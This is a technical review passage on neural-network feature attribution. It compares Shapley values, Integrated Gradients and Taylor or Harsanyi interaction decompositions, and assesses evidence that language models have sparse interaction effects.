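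The running example shows why the relation is loose. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 7, removing $x_2$ lowers it by 8, and removing both lowers it by 9. The table gives the infidelity when we remove only one feature at a time and when we also remove both together, weighting each removal equally.

| Attributions | Single removals | Single and joint removals |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 (7, 8) | 0 | 12 |
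| Shapley value (4, 5) | 9 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients (5, 4) | 10 | 6.7 |
| Gradient×Input (13, 8) | 18 | 60 |
| Best possible for all three removals (5, 6) | 4 | 4 |

Occlusion-1 fails the principles but does perfectly when the test removes one feature at a time, because that is what it measures. Methods that satisfy completeness do better once the test also includes removing the whole input. Even then, the best possible scores, $(5,6)$, add up to 11 and so break complete allocation. How well infidelity agrees with the principles therefore depends on how much of the input the perturbations remove. Removing a square block falls somewhere between removing one pixel and removing the whole image.

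The second test measures how well a method locates an object. A human annotator draws a box of $m$ pixels around the object, and the test computes the fraction of the $m$ pixels with the highest attributions that fall inside the box. Deng and colleagues used ImageNet photographs and two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They kept only images in which the box covered less than 33% of the pixels, because a random ranking scores, on average, the share of the image that the box covers, and so would score well on images with large boxes. Methods that met all three principles did "a bit better on average".

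Deng and colleagues had reported a strong positive correlation in their 2020 paper, which used other principles and six methods. They also compared explanations from first-order terms alone with explanations that included second-order terms. Including second-order terms lowered infidelity from 0.48 to 0.27 on a convolutional network with sigmoid units and from 0.84 to 0.75 on one with softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU. This comparison is better evidence for the Taylor account than the trends are, because it isolates one change, but it supports only the idea that higher-order terms matter.

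The trends only weakly support the principles. By the 2023 verdicts, Occlusion-patch meets one principle, seven methods meet two and six meet three, so any trend is a comparison between two groups and one other method. The authors add that people's idea of where an object is may not match what the network uses. If a classifier recognised boats by the water around them, an accurate explanation of it would get a poor box score.

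### Integrated Gradients and bright pixels

Deng and colleagues suggest that the Shapley value may suit image classification better than Integrated Gradients, although both methods pass. They write that Integrated Gradients usually gives more of an interaction term to pixels with larger values, such as white ones. But Integrated Gradients divides each term according to its exponents, so a pixel's brightness can matter only by changing the sizes of the terms.

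Integrated Gradients can favour bright pixels when a model treats all pixels alike. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(3,1)$, the interaction effect of 36 consists of $3x_1^2x_2 = 27$ and $3x_1x_2^2 = 9$. The larger term is the one in which the brighter pixel has the higher exponent, so Integrated Gradients gives 21 of the 36 to the brighter pixel and 15 to the other, while the Shapley value gives 18 to each. A unit that sums its inputs with similar weights behaves like this, so a bias toward bright pixels is plausible in real networks.

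The 2020 paper better explains why black parts of an object, such as a corgi's dark fur, sometimes disappear from the heatmap. With a black baseline, a black pixel equals its baseline value, so every term that contains it is zero. The Shapley value also gives the pixel zero attribution, because replacing black with black changes nothing. Changing the baseline can solve this problem, but switching from Integrated Gradients to the Shapley value doesn't.

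### Tuning the shares to a goal

Tang, Esnaola and colleagues (2025), in *TaylorPODA*, accept the Taylor framework but replace the principles with three postulates called precision, federation and zero-discrepancy. Together these require a method to assign every term in full and only to the features it concerns. They argue that any fixed split of interaction effects, such as the Shapley value's equal shares, can be arbitrary, particularly when we know little about the model.

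Their method instead adjusts the shares for each prediction to minimise an error, which measures how far the output remains from its full value as features are restored in the order of their attributions. In the running example, restoring $x_1$ first leaves an error of 8 and restoring $x_2$ first leaves an error of 7. The error is therefore lower for any split that ranks $x_2$ first, which includes every split that gives $x_1$ less than 3.5 of the 6 units. Here it is lower for the Shapley value than for Integrated Gradients, but it is the same for $(4,5)$ and $(1,8)$ because it depends only on the order.

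Tang and colleagues report results competitive with established methods. An explicit goal is better than an unexplained default, but whether a method counts as faithful then depends on which goal is chosen. For example, a reader who cares about the slope at the input would want $x_1$ ranked first.

### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

A method that satisfies the principles may still not answer the questions people use attributions for. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether someone who sees only a feature's attribution can tell how the output would change if that feature moved a little. A loan applicant needs this answer to judge whether a higher credit score would help, as does a doctor who suspects that a model relies on a watermark on an X-ray.

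Their theorem covers complete and linear methods. Complete has its usual meaning, with an average over baselines if there are several. Linear has a narrower meaning than elsewhere. It requires that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Any method that meets the three principles on the whole model is linear in this sense, because no Taylor term in such a model contains more than one feature. Bilodeau and colleagues use piecewise linear models, which have no Taylor series at their kinks, but Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value are complete and linear for those too.

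Three models with one feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0 are enough to see how the proof works:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Change from 1 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.1 |
| B: rises to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then falls with slope −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| C: $2 - x$ | 2 | 1 | −1 | −0.1 |

With one feature, completeness fixes the attribution. Models A and B get the same attribution although they respond to the feature in opposite ways. B and C get opposite attributions although they are identical for all values between 0.9 and 1.1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model has both that behaviour and that number as its attribution. This holds if the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest and the class of models is rich enough to bend between the two, as ReLU networks are.

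The result is a limit on tests that use only the attribution. Such a test has a specificity, the rate at which it correctly keeps one hypothesis, and a sensitivity, the rate at which it correctly rejects it. In the worst case over all models, the two add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin flip. A test that uses the slope at the input has no such limit if the neighbourhood is small enough. In the example, Gradient×Input gives 1, −1 and −1, all with the correct sign, although it fails the principles that Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value pass.

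A worst case over all models might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They considered models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. If the baseline values average zero and their $n$th powers average between ½ and 1, they state that the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. With other baselines the rate can be much lower. For example, it is only about 2% with a single baseline at 0.8 and $n = 2$.

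The experiments are more persuasive. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They then changed single features by up to 10% of their range and recorded whether the output rose or fell and whether it varied unusually much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores predicted these outcomes at close to chance level in almost all cases. Three local methods, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images.

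A defender of the principles can fairly reply that attributions divide the change from the baseline and were never meant to predict the effects of small moves, but people do use them for such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. Such an inference can fail even when a feature is removed completely. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with baseline $(-1,-1)$, both features have zero attribution, although removing either one alone changes the output.

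Other impossibility results support the same conclusion. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret proved that no complete method can depend only on the weights for piecewise linear models. Hidde Fokkema and colleagues showed that continuous attribution methods can fail to indicate how to change a decision for inputs near the decision boundary. Linear models avoid these problems in one respect, because all the common methods recover their behaviour exactly.

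Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question first and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a watermark matters, we can change its pixels at random many times and see whether the output changes. For ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%, without false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so for whole photographs this approach needs a narrower question or a better search.

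## Whether the decompositions hold for trained networks

Whether a trained network has a list of effects to share depends on the account. A Harsanyi dividend adds and subtracts finitely many masked outputs, so it exists for any model that returns a number, including decision trees and networks with kinks. Taylor terms exist only if the model has derivatives of every order at the baseline. For them to match the dividends, the Taylor series must also add up to the model's output at every masked input. In their proof of this match, Deng and colleagues write the output as an infinite sum without stating a condition for convergence.

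### A ReLU unit with no Taylor terms

Take a single unit with two features:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

The input is $(1,1)$ and the baseline is $(0,0)$. Near the baseline, the unit's pre-activation value is about −1, so its output is 0. Every derivative at the baseline is therefore zero, and the Taylor series converges to 0 at $(1,1)$, where the output is 1.

The Harsanyi dividends avoid this problem. The masked outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so each feature has an independent effect of 0 and the pair has an interaction effect of 1. Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½, because the unit is active, with a slope of 1 in both features, for the second half of the straight-line path. The Shapley value also gives each feature ½. Both methods therefore share out an interaction effect that the Taylor account doesn't contain.

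A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its Taylor series at a baseline inside one of the linear pieces has no terms above first order. Taken literally, the Taylor-interaction account would then imply that no ReLU network has interaction effects. If the baseline lies on a kink, where two pieces meet, the series may not exist. A black image is such a baseline for a ReLU network without biases, because the input to every ReLU is then exactly zero.

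The rules for the Shapley value and Occlusion-1 still hold, since we can derive them from masked outputs alone. The rule for Integrated Gradients is harder to justify. For $\text{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-2)$ at the same input and baseline, the pair again has a dividend of 1 and the features have no independent effects. The unit is active only on the last third of the line, so Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ two thirds and $x_2$ one third. The series at the baseline has no nonzero terms, so there are no exponents to divide by, even though the split resembles a division by exponents.

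We could replace the ReLU with a polynomial that approximates it closely over the relevant range. Integrated Gradients splits each term of that polynomial among its variables in proportion to their degrees, and its attributions approach ⅔ and ⅓ as the fit improves, provided the polynomial's slopes also converge to the ReLU's away from the kink. The rule then holds in the limit, but the terms belong to the chosen polynomial and not to the network, and another polynomial that fits equally well would have different terms.

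### Softplus in place of ReLU

The smooth approximation that Deng and colleagues suggest for ReLU networks uses softplus units, which approach ReLU as their sharpness $\beta$ grows:

$$s_\beta(u) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta u}\right)$$

Having all derivatives is not enough, because the series must also reach the input. A power series converges only as far as the nearest point at which the function breaks down, and complex numbers count. For softplus, the nearest such points are $u = \pm i\pi/\beta$, where the logarithm's argument is zero. In our example the total $u$ is −1 at the baseline and 1 at the input, a distance of 2. The distance from −1 to the breakdown points is $\sqrt{1+\pi^2/\beta^2}$. The series therefore converges at the input only if

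$$2 < \sqrt{1+\frac{\pi^2}{\beta^2}}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \beta < \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 1.81$$

The table below gives the effects for several values of $\beta$. For every value, the output changes by exactly 1, and Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give each feature ½.

| Unit | Independent effect of each feature | Interaction effect | Taylor series at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
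| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | 0.38 | 0.24 | converges to the output |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1.8$ | 0.30 | 0.40 | converges to the output |
| Softplus, $\beta = 5$ | 0.14 | 0.73 | diverges |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 0.07 | 0.86 | diverges |
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | converges to 0 |

At the largest sharpness for which the Taylor account works, about 60% of the change in output comes from single features, compared with none in the ReLU unit. A unit with $\beta = 10$ resembles ReLU much more closely, but its terms of degree 10 alone add up to about 12.5.

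The limit also falls as the unit's total covers a wider range. If it ran from −10 to 10 instead of −1 to 1, the sharpness would have to stay below 0.18. Large language models often use smooth units, but this helps only partly. GELU, the unit in several early language models, has a series that converges everywhere, but attention layers divide by sums of exponentials. Those sums are zero at some complex inputs, so the series for the whole network will generally converge only within a finite range.

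The smooth approximation does work for quantities that don't depend on a series. The dividends in the table approach those of the ReLU unit, and the attributions don't change. So we can use softplus to study a ReLU network's dividends and attributions, but not its individual Taylor terms, because the softplus terms have no limit.

In their 2023 paper on sparse interactions, Ren and colleagues propose using finite differences to measure the derivatives of ReLU networks over a step instead of at a point. For the first unit above, the mixed second difference at the baseline is 0 for steps up to ½, about 0.89 for a step of ¾, and 1 for a step of 1. The full step from baseline to input gives the dividend itself, so finite differences recover the interaction effect only when they measure the same thing as masking.

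### The fitting experiment

Deng and colleagues tested their formulas on two models, a quadratic polynomial and a three-layer network of sigmoid units, both trained on the MNIST digits. They computed attributions twice, once with the method itself and once from Taylor terms, and reported the distance between the two results as a percentage of the size of the method's attributions.

| Method | Quadratic model | Sigmoid network |
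|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion-1 | 0 | 2.46% |
| Occlusion-patch, 2×2 pixels | 0 | 2.36% |
| Prediction Difference | 0 | 2.69% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.12% | 0.82% |
| Expected Gradients | 0.16% | 0.90% |
| Shapley value | 0 | 1.18% |

Deng and colleagues computed only first- and second-order terms. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which gives about 308,000 second-order terms and 81 million third-order terms. The quadratic model has no terms above second order, so a perfect match confirms the algebra and the code. The small errors for the two gradient methods were avoidable, although Deng and colleagues call them unavoidable errors of the integral. The slope of a quadratic function changes at a constant rate along the path, so a sum that sampled the middle of each step would have been exact.

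For the sigmoid network, the errors follow a pattern that supports the sharing rules. If the omitted terms are mainly third-order, Occlusion-1 should have about three times the error of Integrated Gradients. About 99% of third-order terms involve three different pixels, and Occlusion-1 gives each pixel the whole term, while Integrated Gradients gives each a third. The reported errors are 2.46% for Occlusion-1 and 0.82% for Integrated Gradients. The errors of Prediction Difference and Expected Gradients have nearly the same ratio. The Shapley value should match Integrated Gradients here but has a somewhat larger error, perhaps because it cannot be computed exactly for so many pixels.

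The baseline limits what we can conclude. Deng and colleagues generated it by adding Gaussian noise to the input, so the series only had to be accurate over the distance that the noise created. For a sigmoid unit whose total input moves from −2 to −1.5, the first two orders predict the change in output to within about 1%. If the total input moves from −2 to 3, they overestimate the change by 83%, and adding more terms doesn't help because the series diverges.

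The black or average images that people use as baselines can lie much farther from the input. The experiment therefore supports the Taylor account close to an input, for a small smooth network, but can't show that the account holds for a distant baseline.

### Counting and computing dividends

Dividends avoid the convergence problem, but there are $2^n$ of them for $n$ features, counting the empty set. To get them all, we run the model on every masked input and then subtract, one feature at a time. This takes 1,024 model runs and 5,120 subtractions for ten features, and over a billion runs for thirty.

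This is why the experiments analyse only a few features. Ren and colleagues chose ten words from each sentence. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, chose five white and five black stones on each board and treated the rest as fixed background. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Primitive Representation Structures for Image Generation*, cut each generated image into 36 patches and analysed nine of them. These dividends describe the chosen features against one fixed background, and interactions with that background count as part of the chosen features' own effects.

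The dividends of large sets also amplify errors. Ren and colleagues note that if each output has independent random noise, the variance of a dividend is $2^{|S|}$ times the variance of the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the dividend of ten features has a typical error of 0.32. The Shapley value has a typical error of at most 0.014 because it averages differences between outputs. The errors in the dividends cancel only when we add up all the equal shares that make up the Shapley value.

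### Conditions for few sizeable dividends

Quanshi Zhang's group claims that most of these dividends are close to zero in a well-trained network. Ren and colleagues prove a version of this under three conditions:

- No set with more than $M$ features has a nonzero dividend, where $M$ is smaller than $n$.
- The average output over masked inputs does not fall as the number of features present rises.
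- The average output doesn't fall too quickly when features disappear. With $m'$ features present it must be at least $(m'/m)^p$ times the average with $m$ present, for some fixed $p$.

All outputs here are measured relative to the baseline output. The last condition implies that the output with all $n$ features present is at most $n^p$ times the average independent effect of a single feature. With ten features and $p = 1.5$, that is a factor of about 32. Because the dividends sum to this output, only a limited number can be large unless large positive and negative ones cancel. Ren and colleagues' proof uses this to bound the number of sizeable dividends for each set size. The bound grows roughly as $n^p$ and becomes weak when the cancellation is strong.

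The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The unit $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ violates the last condition because either feature alone gives 0, which is less than any positive fraction of the 1 that both features give together. The unit still has only one nonzero dividend.

Ren and colleagues checked the conditions in three language models, using 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They counted a dividend as sizeable if it was at least 5% of the largest one for the same sentence.

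| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences whose average output rises as required | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Sizeable dividends, average out of 1,024 | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Theoretical bound, average | 198 | 293 | 184 |
| Sizeable dividends where the output does not rise as required | 43 | 80 | 66 |

The counts vary widely around their averages. For OPT-1.3B, for example, the mean is 29 and the standard deviation is 52. Ren and colleagues also set $M$ to nine, so the condition on set size excluded only one of the 1,024 sets. Still, the counts are well below the bound, and they are fairly low even for the sentences that the theorem doesn't cover.

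Some functions have no short list of nonzero dividends. If the output is 1 when any of ten patches of blue sky is present, all 1,023 non-empty sets have dividends of 1 or −1. Parity is worse because its dividends can also be far larger than its outputs. If the output is 1 for an odd number of features, −1 for a nonzero even number and 0 for none, the dividend of all ten features is −1,023. Ren and colleagues list both cases as exceptions, along with random noise and periodic functions. They argue that parity is not typical of classification and that a network's whole OR rule could count as one concept.

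A short list of nonzero dividends is also weaker evidence for concepts inside a network than it may seem. A linear model of ten features has at most ten, whether or not anyone trained it. The proof uses only the network's outputs, not its architecture. Ren and colleagues regard this as a sign that sparse interactions are universal, but it also means the theorem can't show how a network computes its answer.

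### AND and OR effects

Zhou and colleagues later gave OR rules their own effects by splitting each masked output into an AND part and an OR part. An OR effect applies when at least one feature in its set is present. For example, if either of two cues adds 5 to the output and having both still adds only 5, the Harsanyi dividends are 5 for each cue and −5 for the pair. The split replaces these with a single OR effect of 5.

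This creates almost twice as many possible effects as there are outputs to match, so the outputs no longer determine the effects. Zhou and colleagues choose the split that minimizes the total size of the effects, a standard way to make most of them zero, and let each output shift slightly to absorb noise. The resulting list is sparse partly because this procedure favors sparse lists.

The choice isn't always unique even then. In the running example, with outputs of 1 and 2 for the single features and 9 for both, two lists fit equally well:

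| | $x_1$ alone | $x_2$ alone | AND effect | OR effect | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends only | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| With an OR effect | 0 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 |

Sharing each interaction equally gives $(4,5)$ from either list, because the Shapley value depends only on the masked outputs. But the two lists contain different values for the interaction effect and for the effect of $x_1$ alone.

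The Go results are less tidy than those for language models. Zhou and colleagues found that 80% to 85% of effects were negligible in the value network of KataGo, a program that has beaten top human players. They counted an effect as negligible if it was below 15% of the largest, three times the threshold for the language models. For ten stones, that would still leave about 150 to 200 patterns among the 1,024 sets. Most of the sizeable patterns involved many stones and didn't carry over from one board to another. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the training games, where the numbers of black and white stones are nearly equal. Whatever the cause, a strong network can come close to violating the condition that large sets have no effect.

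Chen and colleagues report sparse OR effects in four image generators. Each effect is a list of changes to an intermediate layer's activations, and most entries are close to zero. But the method first searches for the smallest activation change that still reproduces a group of patches, so it already favours small entries.

### Results on larger language models

Two papers from 2026 extend the evidence to newer models. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) finds a few strong AND and OR effects and a long tail of weak ones in models such as Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4, on financial text and Wikipedia articles. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, finds the same pattern for 20 randomly chosen inputs per setting. It pools the effects of all 20 inputs and divides them all by the largest, so a single input with one very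 strong effect could make the effects of the other 19 look negligible.

A sorted curve doesn't show how much the tail matters in total. Almost a thousand dividends, each just under 5% of the largest, could add up to nearly 50 times the largest. A better test drops the weak effects and checks whether the rest still predict the masked outputs. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) runs this test and reports a minimal error when keeping only the strongest 3% or 5% of effects. For ten words, 3% of the dividends would be about 30, close to the counts of Ren and colleagues.

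This test is informative only because it leaves out some effects. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) bases its analysis on the exact match obtained by summing all the dividends, which holds for any function.

### Checks in a Fourier basis

A separate line of work reaches a similar conclusion with a different decomposition and much longer inputs. *SPEX* (2025) writes the masked outputs as a Fourier series, in which each set $T$ contributes a fixed amount whose sign depends on whether an even or odd number of its features are present:

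$$f(x_S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

If only $s$ coefficients $F(T)$ matter and none involves more than $d$ features, SPEX can find them with computation that grows roughly as $s \cdot d \cdot n$. It handles inputs of about 1,000 features, which have about half a million pairs. On three datasets, it reconstructed language-model outputs about 20% better than other attribution and interaction methods. SPEX relies on sparsity, so it would do badly on outputs that lack it.

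A function can have few nonzero Fourier coefficients but many nonzero dividends, or the reverse. Parity has one nonzero Fourier coefficient but a nonzero dividend for every set, while an AND of $d$ features has one nonzero dividend but $2^d$ nonzero Fourier coefficients. If no interaction involves more than $d$ features, the two counts differ by a factor of at most $2^d$, so they roughly agree when the important sets are small. The SPEX results therefore support the claim of Zhang's group mainly where few words interact at a time.

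*ProxySPEX* (2025) also reports that strong interactions in language models are often hierarchical, meaning that when a large set matters, its smaller subsets usually matter too. This pattern may not carry over to dividends, because it can come from the Fourier basis as well as from the model. For example, a pure AND of three words has nonzero Fourier coefficients for every pair and every single word, although no pair or single word has any effect at baseline.

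### What a short list means for the shares

A short list of dividends would make the Shapley value easy to calculate, since each feature's value is the sum of its equal shares of the few dividends that involve it. ProxySPEX similarly uses its sparse Fourier model to compute Shapley values and other common scores without running the language model again.

The number of sizeable dividends alone doesn't limit the error in the Shapley values, though. With ten features, dropping every dividend below 5% of the largest could in the worst case change a feature's Shapley value by about five times the largest dividend. The prediction test gives a much tighter bound: if a short list predicts every masked output to within 0.1, its Shapley values are within 0.2 of the true ones, because each is an average of differences between two outputs. The largest prediction error over the masked inputs is therefore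 a more useful measure than the number of effects for anyone who wants Shapley values.

The same test guarantees much less about the individual dividends. An error of 0.1 in every predicted output could change the dividend of a ten-feature set by up to 102. Two short lists can therefore give nearly the same Shapley values but differ in which words they show acting together. The length of the list also depends on the value used to represent absent words.

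Integrated Gradients can't be computed from Harsanyi dividends, even from a complete list of them. It takes a few dozen to a few hundred gradient evaluations along the straight line from the baseline to the input, however many features there are. The computation grows exponentially with the number of features only if we also want to see the individual effects that the method divides among them.
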